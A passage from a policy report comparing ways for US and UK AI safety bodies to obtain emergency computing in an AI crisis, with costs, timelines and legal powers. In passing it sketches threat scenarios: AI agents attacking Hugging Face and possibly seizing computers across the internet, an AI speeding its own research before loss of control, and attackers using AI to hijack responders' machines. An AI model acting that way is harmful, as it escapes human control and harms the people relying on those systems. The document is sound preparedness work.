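Secrecy also changes which machines are suitable. The Department of Energy's laboratories have cleared staff and classified systems. Those systems were of no use to civilian biologists in 2020 but could be among the most useful in an AI crisis. A university machine with hundreds of users might be ruled out. A pool for sensitive work would probably be smaller than the Consortium and organised around different members.

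### There is time

The Consortium took 15 days to get from the first talks to its first project. That was fast for research computing, but the work it supported usually took months. Jake Taylor wrote for the Belfer Center that the founders wanted projects that could make a difference within six months. An organiser told DCD that the effort had to be "really, really fast", but in a pandemic that could still mean weeks.

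Some AI crises would be over, or out of control, much sooner. AISI's machines were isolated less than an hour after its security alert. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months of his September essay, a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over computers across the internet. Defenders in such an attack would need to cut connections and cancel passwords at once, so a committee that reviews proposals at a scheduled meeting would be no help on the first day.

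A standing pool could respond faster than the Consortium did, because setting up the Consortium took most of the 15 days. If the pool reviewed proposals and gave researchers access as quickly as the Consortium later did, it could supply computing in two to four days. That would be too slow for containment but soon enough to retest a model, read the logs or look for the same weakness elsewhere.

Many crises would also continue after the first emergency. METR's investigation took four weeks to reach publication. If a developer or a thief puts a model's weights online, nobody can recall them, and people will find new uses for the model over months. An AI system might also gain dangerous abilities gradually. Wasil and colleagues describe a company whose AI speeds up its own research tenfold and shows warning signs in tests before anyone loses control. A government that noticed such signs early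 would have time to test the system properly, but it might not agree that there was a crisis until that time had passed.

The pandemic was unusual in that the public was clearly alarmed and there was still a long period in which research could help. An AI crisis could easily have only one of these conditions.

### The machines stay usable

The virus kept people away from computer centres but did not damage the computers. Even so, some supercomputers became unavailable in May 2020, after intruders used stolen login details to get into machines in several European countries. Operators shut down ARCHER, Britain's national supercomputer, for more than a week, and centres in Germany and Switzerland also shut down machines. Some of the affected centres were supporting work on COVID-19. In at least some cases, the intruders appear to have wanted to mine cryptocurrency rather than obstruct research.

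An attacker using AI might be more interested in the responders' machines, either to disable them or to run more copies of the AI. Cloud accounts are an obvious target because stolen credentials give remote access to computing. A cloud company that discovers the theft may freeze many accounts while it investigates, including the responders' accounts. Precautions can also cost responders their access without any further attack, as when AISI cut off its own staff from the most capable models.

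On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to the American Security Project, a think tank that wants stronger federal protection for AI data centres. It calls this the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centres able to run AI. No AI system caused the strikes, but they show that a government's enemies may target such sites in a wider conflict.

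Attackers can also stop a data centre without breaking into it, by cutting off its electricity or the water that most data centres need for cooling. Hackers linked to the Chinese government have had access to some American power and water networks for years. According to the American Security Project, someone who controlled the workloads at a single large data centre could also make its power demand jump or fall by more than 100 megawatts, and perhaps cause failures elsewhere on the grid.

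A pool with many owners is partly protected against the loss of any one site. The Consortium had machines in dozens of places, and losing any one of them, even Summit, would have left the rest running. Copying this protection within one company is expensive, since a fully duplicated data centre needs a second set of power, cooling and AI hardware. But a single attack could still affect many sites if they use the same software or accept the same login. The shared application system that helped so much in 2020 could become a weak point if it also stored passwords for every machine. A pool for AI emergencies would need a way to work with some of its members disconnected, which would make it less convenient to use than the Consortium was.

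### The crises that fit best and worst

The table applies the six conditions to five kinds of AI crisis. The judgements are approximate, and a real event might move from one row to another.

| Crisis | Owners lend | Machines suit | Computing is scarce | Results open | Enough time | Machines usable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous ability in a model whose weights are public | Likely | Recent AI machines | Often | Partly | Weeks or months | Likely |
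| A failure in a closed model, with the developer's help | Likely, mainly the developer | Developer's own | Sometimes | Partly | Usually | Likely |
| Theft of a closed model's weights | Mixed | Secure AI machines | Sometimes | Rarely | Days to months | Uncertain |
| A developer that refuses to cooperate | Public owners and rivals | Only if officials obtain the weights | Rarely at first | Rarely | Weeks | Likely |
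| A fast attack by AI agents | Uncertain | Partly | Rarely at first | Rarely | Hours | Doubtful |

The precedent best fits a crisis in which a published model proves to have a dangerous ability. Suppose someone finds a way to remove the safeguards from a model that anyone can download, and the model can then give substantial help with biological weapons. No company could withhold access. Investigators would want to run many copies of the model, test how easily ordinary users could remove the safeguards, and train detectors for services that host it. Universities, laboratories and cloud firms could share this work on recent AI machines, as they shared drug screening in 2020, and the work would remain useful for months. The biological details would have to stay within a small, secure group, so only some participants could see everything.

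The 2020 precedent fits less well when a closed model fails and its developer helps, although such a failure may be easier to deal with. The developer already has the weights, suitable machines and engineers who know the system. The government mainly needs independent people inside the company, with enough computing power to run tests without asking permission for each one. Borrowed public machines would be useful for reading copies of the logs, especially if investigators do not want to rely on the developer's own model to do it.

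If a model is stolen and the developer gives officials a copy, they can use secure computers to find out what the thief can do with it. Extra processors would do little to speed up the search for the thief, which is mostly a job for intelligence agencies and the police.

If a developer refused to cooperate, legal action would have to come first. Rivals might offer ample computing, but no one could use it until a court or government order forced the developer to hand over the model or its records.

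A fast attack is the worst fit for the consortium model. The pooled computers would become available only after the decisive hours, they might be under attack themselves, and their owners might need them for their own defence. The model would fit better once the attack was contained, because investigators would then have days or weeks to read logs, reproduce the behaviour and check other systems for the same fault, as they did after the Hugging Face incident.

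## Ways to arrange emergency computing for AI bodies, and what each costs

CAISI or AISI could obtain surge compute in an AI crisis in at least six ways: a volunteer pool, an extended Reserve, priority on public machines, cloud contracts signed in advance, a secure cluster of its own, or compulsory orders to companies. The computing would be fairly cheap by the AI industry's standards. The options differ mainly in how fast they work, how well they protect secrets and who controls the machines.

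### One request and its price

Suppose an AI body needs 2,000 AI chips for 14 days, or 672,000 chip-hours. That is 2% of the chips in a 100,000-chip cluster. If the chips are B200s, their combined peak is 4,500 petaflops at 16 bits, about a third more than the estimated requirement for reading logs at METR's highest rate at OpenAI.

The cloud companies Nebius and AWS list hourly rates for the main NVIDIA chips in *AI Cloud pricing* and *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*.

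| Provider and chip | Price per chip-hour | Price of the request |
|---|---|---|
| Nebius, H100 | $4.50 | $3.0 million |
| AWS, H100 | $5.19 | $3.5 million |
| Nebius, B200 | $8.50 | $5.7 million |
| AWS, B200 in its government cloud | $12.87 | $8.6 million |
| AWS, B300 in its government cloud | $14.63 | $9.8 million |

*Nebius' prices are from November 2026. AWS's are from August 2026, before an update it had scheduled for October. The totals are the hourly prices multiplied by 672,000.*

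At these prices, the request would take between 30% and 98% of CAISI's yearly $10 million. Rental prices rose during 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, so a budget based on old prices could be too small.

A listed price also doesn't mean chips are available. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that on-demand rental capacity had sold out. A crisis would worsen the shortage if it made companies want more computing for their own defence.

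### A volunteer pool

A volunteer pool would work much as the Consortium did. An official would ask the owners of large computers for time, a committee would match the request to machines, and the AI body's staff would go through onboarding at each host. Starting from nothing, the process might again take about nine days from the first call to the White House. An existing pool might take two to four days.

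In this example, donors would give away computing worth $3 million to $10 million at list prices, compared with the $400,000 of usage that METR received from OpenAI. A large cloud company could supply all 2,000 chips alone. If ten owners gave 200 chips each, the investigators would have to install their software at ten sites and would struggle to run thousands of interacting agents in a single experiment.

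A pool costs almost nothing between emergencies and leaves no machines idle. But nobody has to contribute, and the donors' conflicts of interest make it a poor choice for a secret investigation.

### The Reserve, extended to AI

If the Reserve worked as planned, the AI body would report the crisis to the programme office, which would seek approval for an activation and then assign machines. The planners set no deadline for approval, but computing might start two to four days after it was given.

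To extend this plan to AI, the office would need criteria for AI emergencies, machines secure enough to hold model weights, an exception to the rule on publishing data and code, and CAISI's parent institute as a member.

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 Federation of American Scientists memo by a fellow in its policy programme, recommends a much larger version of CAISI. It suggests that this body might coordinate with the Reserve's pilot office to explore the need for surge computing in AI crises. The suggestion is a single sentence in a long memo, and the government has not announced such an arrangement.

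With the blueprint's 20% of extra capacity, an agency that planned to buy 10,000 chips would buy 12,000 and give up 2,000 in an emergency. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a data centre built around H100s cost about $45,000 per chip in 2024. At that price, the additional 2,000 would cost $90 million. Spread over four years, and with electricity included, that comes to about $24 million a year. Newer chips would probably cost more. Other researchers would use the extra chips between emergencies, so the money would not be wasted if no crisis came.

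### Priority on public research machines

A priority clause is a term in a machine's funding agreement or operating rules that lets a named body go to the front of the queue. When the AI body called, the computing centre would stop assigning other users' jobs to the nodes the body needed. Jobs already running there would be allowed to finish, so nobody would lose work in progress. If the centre limited jobs to 24 hours, all the nodes would be free within a day. The AI body would need its accounts and software in place beforehand.

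AISI already has priority access to Isambard-AI. The example workload would occupy 37% of its chips for two weeks. AISI might not have to pay, but other researchers would lose those 672,000 chip-hours.

A similar clause could go in two obvious places in the United States. One is the National AI Research Resource, a National Science Foundation pilot that gives researchers and teachers access to computing, data and AI models. Under the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the pilot will work with technology companies to offer researchers more private-sector computing, and the government will prepare a permanent operation, MeriTalk reported. The plan is meant to help academics and small companies. Companies supply some of the resources, so the government would need their consent to give CAISI priority on those machines.

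The other is the Department of Energy's platform for the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The platform is meant to connect the department's supercomputers with scientific datasets and AI models, according to Banyan Hill's *The Manhattan Project for AI Is Finally Here*, an investment newsletter that quotes the order. The mission covers national security as well as scientific discovery, so testing a dangerous AI model might fit its mandate.

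The Department of Energy could write a priority clause for its own machines without asking a company. The programme that gave the Consortium its hours on Summit is a partial precedent, because it lists national emergencies among its purposes. CAISI would need more definite rules that name it and specify a minimum number of chips and a deadline for delivery.

Frontier, which succeeded Summit at Oak Ridge, should be able to supply this amount. It has about 37,600 graphics processors, so 2,000 would be about 5% of the machine. But they are AMD chips and slower at AI work than B200s, so CAISI might need more of them. It would also have to make sure, before a crisis, that its software ran on them.

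The clause could cover the Energy Department's classified systems for work on secret material. Investigators could also use it to get time quickly on an ordinary university machine, but it would do little to protect a developer's model weights there.

### Cloud contracts signed in advance

Under a cloud contract, most of the slow work happens before the crisis. The AI body opens an account, gets approval from its security staff, installs its software and runs a trial. When it needs more chips, an employee books them and starts the job.

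Part of this already exists. Since June 2026, US government customers have been able to reserve blocks of NVIDIA chips in Amazon's government cloud, according to AWS (2026). AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* sets out the booking rules:

- A block can start as little as 30 minutes after a customer finds it, or up to eight weeks ahead.
- Each block can have up to 64 instances, which for these chips means 64 servers with eight chips each.
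- A customer can hold 256 instances in total on any date.
- The customer cannot cancel.

The example needs 250 servers, in at least four blocks, and the limit is 256. All the accounts in a customer's organisation share that limit, so another office's booking could leave CAISI with too few servers. AWS also charges for the whole reservation in advance. If investigators discovered on the second day that the alarm was false, the government would already have paid for all fourteen days. It could book a few days at first and try to extend, but the chips might no longer be available.

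A bigger problem is that customers can book only what AWS has available, so an account like this lets an AI body buy chips quickly but doesn't guarantee it any. To be sure of getting 2,000 chips, it would need a contract that obliges the provider to supply them.

Renting 2,000 H100s all year would cost about $41 million, based on the $2.35 per chip-hour that SemiAnalysis reported for one-year contracts in March 2026. For that money, the body could make the same request more than 13 times at Nebius' on-demand price. Renting all year would make sense only if the body had ordinary work for most of the chips, or if it expected on-demand chips to be impossible to find in a crisis.

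Interruptible rentals may offer a cheaper method. Nebius offers B200s from $0.99 an hour, instead of $8.50, to customers who accept that it can take the chips back. A government could pay a provider to rent out 2,000 chips on these terms and hand them over within a few hours of a request. The fee would depend on how much more the provider could earn by renting them out without the right to take them back.

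The AI Action Plan also calls for the government to help develop spot and forward markets in computing, like those for other commodities, to free small buyers from long contracts with the largest cloud companies. A forward contract fixes the delivery date, which limits its use in an emergency. An AI body would want an option, which is a right to buy at an agreed price whenever it needs to.

An AI body would be wise to contract with at least two cloud providers, because the large ones have stakes in AI developers. Classified work would require a cloud that the government has cleared for it.

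### A secure cluster owned by the AI body

An AI body with its own machine could stop its routine tests and start work on the crisis within hours. This arrangement would work best for testing a closed model whose developer had agreed to hand over the weights, because investigators could then examine and run the model without using the developer's computers.

The Federation of American Scientists' fellow calls the proposed larger centre "CAISI+". It would test advanced models for dangerous abilities, warn the President and the National Security Council about urgent threats, and do research on AI security. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, including 80 to 150 technical staff and the rest of the organisation. NIST requested $28.0 million for CAISI in 2027, less than half the low end of CAISI+'s yearly running cost.

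The computing part of the proposal is small. The fellow cites other researchers' estimate that 128 to 512 advanced chips would be enough to evaluate frontier models. The core of the system would be air-gapped (cut off from outside networks) and meet Security Level 5, a standard in a guide by the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights against the most capable governments. Existing data centres are not secure enough, so the builders would first have to do new security research.

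Chips are probably a small part of the cost. At $45,000 each, 512 chips in an ordinary data centre would cost about $23 million, or 8% to 15% of the setup estimate.

A cluster of 512 chips would take 55 days to supply 672,000 chip-hours, and one of 128 would take more than seven months. The fellow intends less sensitive tests to run on the Energy Department's machines instead, under a formal partnership. Enlarging the secure core to 2,000 chips would add about $67 million at the same price per chip, not counting the cost of protecting them.

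The cluster would also take time to build. The fellow would begin the security research and procurement in the first six months and start construction between months 12 and 18. In those first six months, CAISI would also seek temporary access to classified computing at the national laboratories, which would be useful even if no one ever built the cluster.

This option offers the best secrecy and the most independence, but it still depends on the developer for the weights. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) writes that an executive order of 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the government early access to their models but does not require it. The order also disclaims any intention to create a licensing system.

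### Compulsory orders under the Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President require companies to accept and prioritise federal contracts for materials and services for national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

In the example, officials would first have to determine that the work served national defence. They would then send a cloud company a priority order for 2,000 chips, and the company would move or delay other customers' work to fill it. The government would still pay, so the order would cost about as much as an ordinary rental. The process could take days, or longer if the company went to court. Officials could save time by drafting the order and opening the accounts beforehand.

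The Act also protects companies from liability for damages that result from complying with an order, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. This matters because a cloud company with no spare chips would have to break contracts with other customers to fill an order.

The Act does not let the government take the machines. It originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

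The reach of the rest of the Act is less clear. President Trump has said that the Act and other existing laws are enough to control AI threats, but experts warn that nobody has tested such laws on the most advanced models (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*).

One uncertainty is what "national defense" covers. According to the Mercatus Center, the legal definition includes homeland security, emergency preparedness under the main disaster law, and critical infrastructure. An AI attack on the power grid would probably qualify, and a published model that could help someone make a biological weapon might. The case would be weaker if a laboratory result suggested a fault in a model but nobody had been harmed.

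It is also unclear what the government could demand. Cloud companies sell computing time and AI developers sell the use of their models, so an order for either would resemble an ordinary purchase, except that the government's order would take priority. But developers of closed models do not sell their weights and usually do not sell versions without safety filters, so a company could argue that the Act does not oblige it to supply them. The memo by the Federation of American Scientists' fellow seems to reflect such doubts, since it asks the White House to review the Act and other emergency laws for gaps, including any need for new powers over model access and computing.

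In October 2023 President Biden relied on the Act to order developers of the largest AI models to report on them, including the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A duty to report is much lighter than a duty to hand over computing or a model, so the order is weak evidence about whether the government could use the Act to require either.

The Act's main powers are also temporary, and they lapsed for several weeks in October and November 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's (2026) text for a stopgap funding law extends them to 11 December 2026. The President signed the law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Orders the government has already placed survive a lapse, so it would be safer to sign a standby contract under the Act while its powers are in force.

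A House bill of March 2026 would limit the President's control over the general civilian distribution of any material to one year, plus up to 180 days (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). That limit would hardly affect a request for two weeks of computing.

Another part of the Act could support a volunteer pool by allowing competing companies to make voluntary agreements with the government that might otherwise break competition law. In June 2026 the administration used this power to bring munitions makers together to work on shortages, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Cloud companies could use a similar agreement to plan who would supply chips in an AI crisis. The power to make these agreements does not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025).

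But Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reported that the munitions agreements had taken nine months to develop, so the companies would have to negotiate an agreement on AI well before a crisis.

The Act applies only in the United States. In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations, including ones that allow property to be requisitioned, but only for a serious emergency that existing law cannot deal with quickly enough.

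### How the six compare

| Arrangement | Time to first job | Secrecy | Independence from AI companies | Standing cost | Idle capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer pool | About 9 days from nothing; 2 to 4 if it exists | Poor | Poor when companies supply the chips | Almost none | None |
| Reserve, extended to AI | 2 to 4 days after approval | Depends on new rules | Good on public machines | $4 million a year, plus about $24 million for 2,000 extra chips | Little, since researchers use the chips |
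| Priority on public machines | Hours to 2 days | Good at national laboratories, weaker at universities | Good | Very little | None |
| Cloud contract | Under an hour to a day, if chips are free | Fair | Mixed | Little for an account; up to $41 million a year for 2,000 guaranteed chips | High if guaranteed chips wait unused |
| Own secure cluster | Hours | Best | Best | Part of $67 million to $155 million a year | Little if routine tests fill it |
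| Compulsory orders | Days, or longer after a legal challenge | Fair | Mixed | Very little | None |

*The times are estimates and assume that staff have accounts and working software, except for a pool that starts from nothing.*

Priority access to public machines looks like the best value. It is fast, costs little to maintain and does not depend on the companies under investigation. AISI has such an arrangement, and the Department of Energy could offer CAISI one. Other researchers would lose computing time, but 5% of a large machine for two weeks is modest compared with the 30% of Frontera that went to COVID-19 work for six months.

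A public machine might be unsuitable or already busy with another emergency, so an AI body would want cloud accounts too. They are cheap to open, and staff could test them with small jobs every month. Deciding whether to pay for guaranteed access to chips is harder. If large requests are rare, the government would save money by renting chips only when it needs them, even at a high price. But rented chips are most likely to run out during a crisis, and the savings would be worth little if the body couldn't get the chips it needed.

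A small secure cluster is harder to replace than a large amount of ordinary computing. If a developer handed over the weights of a dangerous model, a shared university machine or a normal cloud account would not be a safe place to keep them. A laboratory's classified system might do until the cluster was ready. The full CAISI+ budget would pay for much more than emergency computing, so its backers would have to justify most of it on the value of regular testing and research.

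Compulsory orders are best as a fallback. They could move the government to the front of the queue when every chip is taken, but they would add delay and conflict if a company was willing to sell without being forced.

### Who could give the order

In late 2026, no single American official had the job of activating emergency computing for an AI crisis. The answer depended on the arrangement:

- CAISI's managers could rent cloud computing within their budget.
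- The Department of Energy could free time on its own machines.
- The White House science office could ask owners to volunteer, as it did in 2020.
- The President could use the Defense Production Act.

A 2012 executive order delegates the President's power over most industrial services to the Secretary of Commerce. For civilian programmes outside energy, the Secretary of Homeland Security must first determine in writing that the work supports national defence. It should help that CAISI is in the Commerce Department, but Commerce and Homeland Security would both have to act before a company received an order.

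The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October 2026, has no known power to activate computing. Its task is to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. It reports to the President and his chief of staff, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

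The group is to review how the government learns of AI incidents and recommend better ways to respond under existing law, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Its report is due within 120 days, which means by about the start of February 2027 if the period began with the announcement. The President did not say what powers the group would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*.

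Its leaders may still help through their own agencies. The personnel office, for example, could speed up hiring of experts, and the Pentagon and intelligence agencies have secure computers. But none of the leaders is from the Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation, which own or fund most of the public research machines. The February report would be a natural place to recommend who should have the power to activate emergency computing.

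Several of the Consortium's founders are in a better position to arrange emergency computing. Kratsios is back at the White House science office, and the Energy Department put Gil in charge of the Genesis Mission at its start. Dabbar became deputy secretary of commerce, the department that includes CAISI, in 2025. Together they could probably arrange a loan of public machines in a few phone calls, but a written agreement between their departments would still exist after they left.
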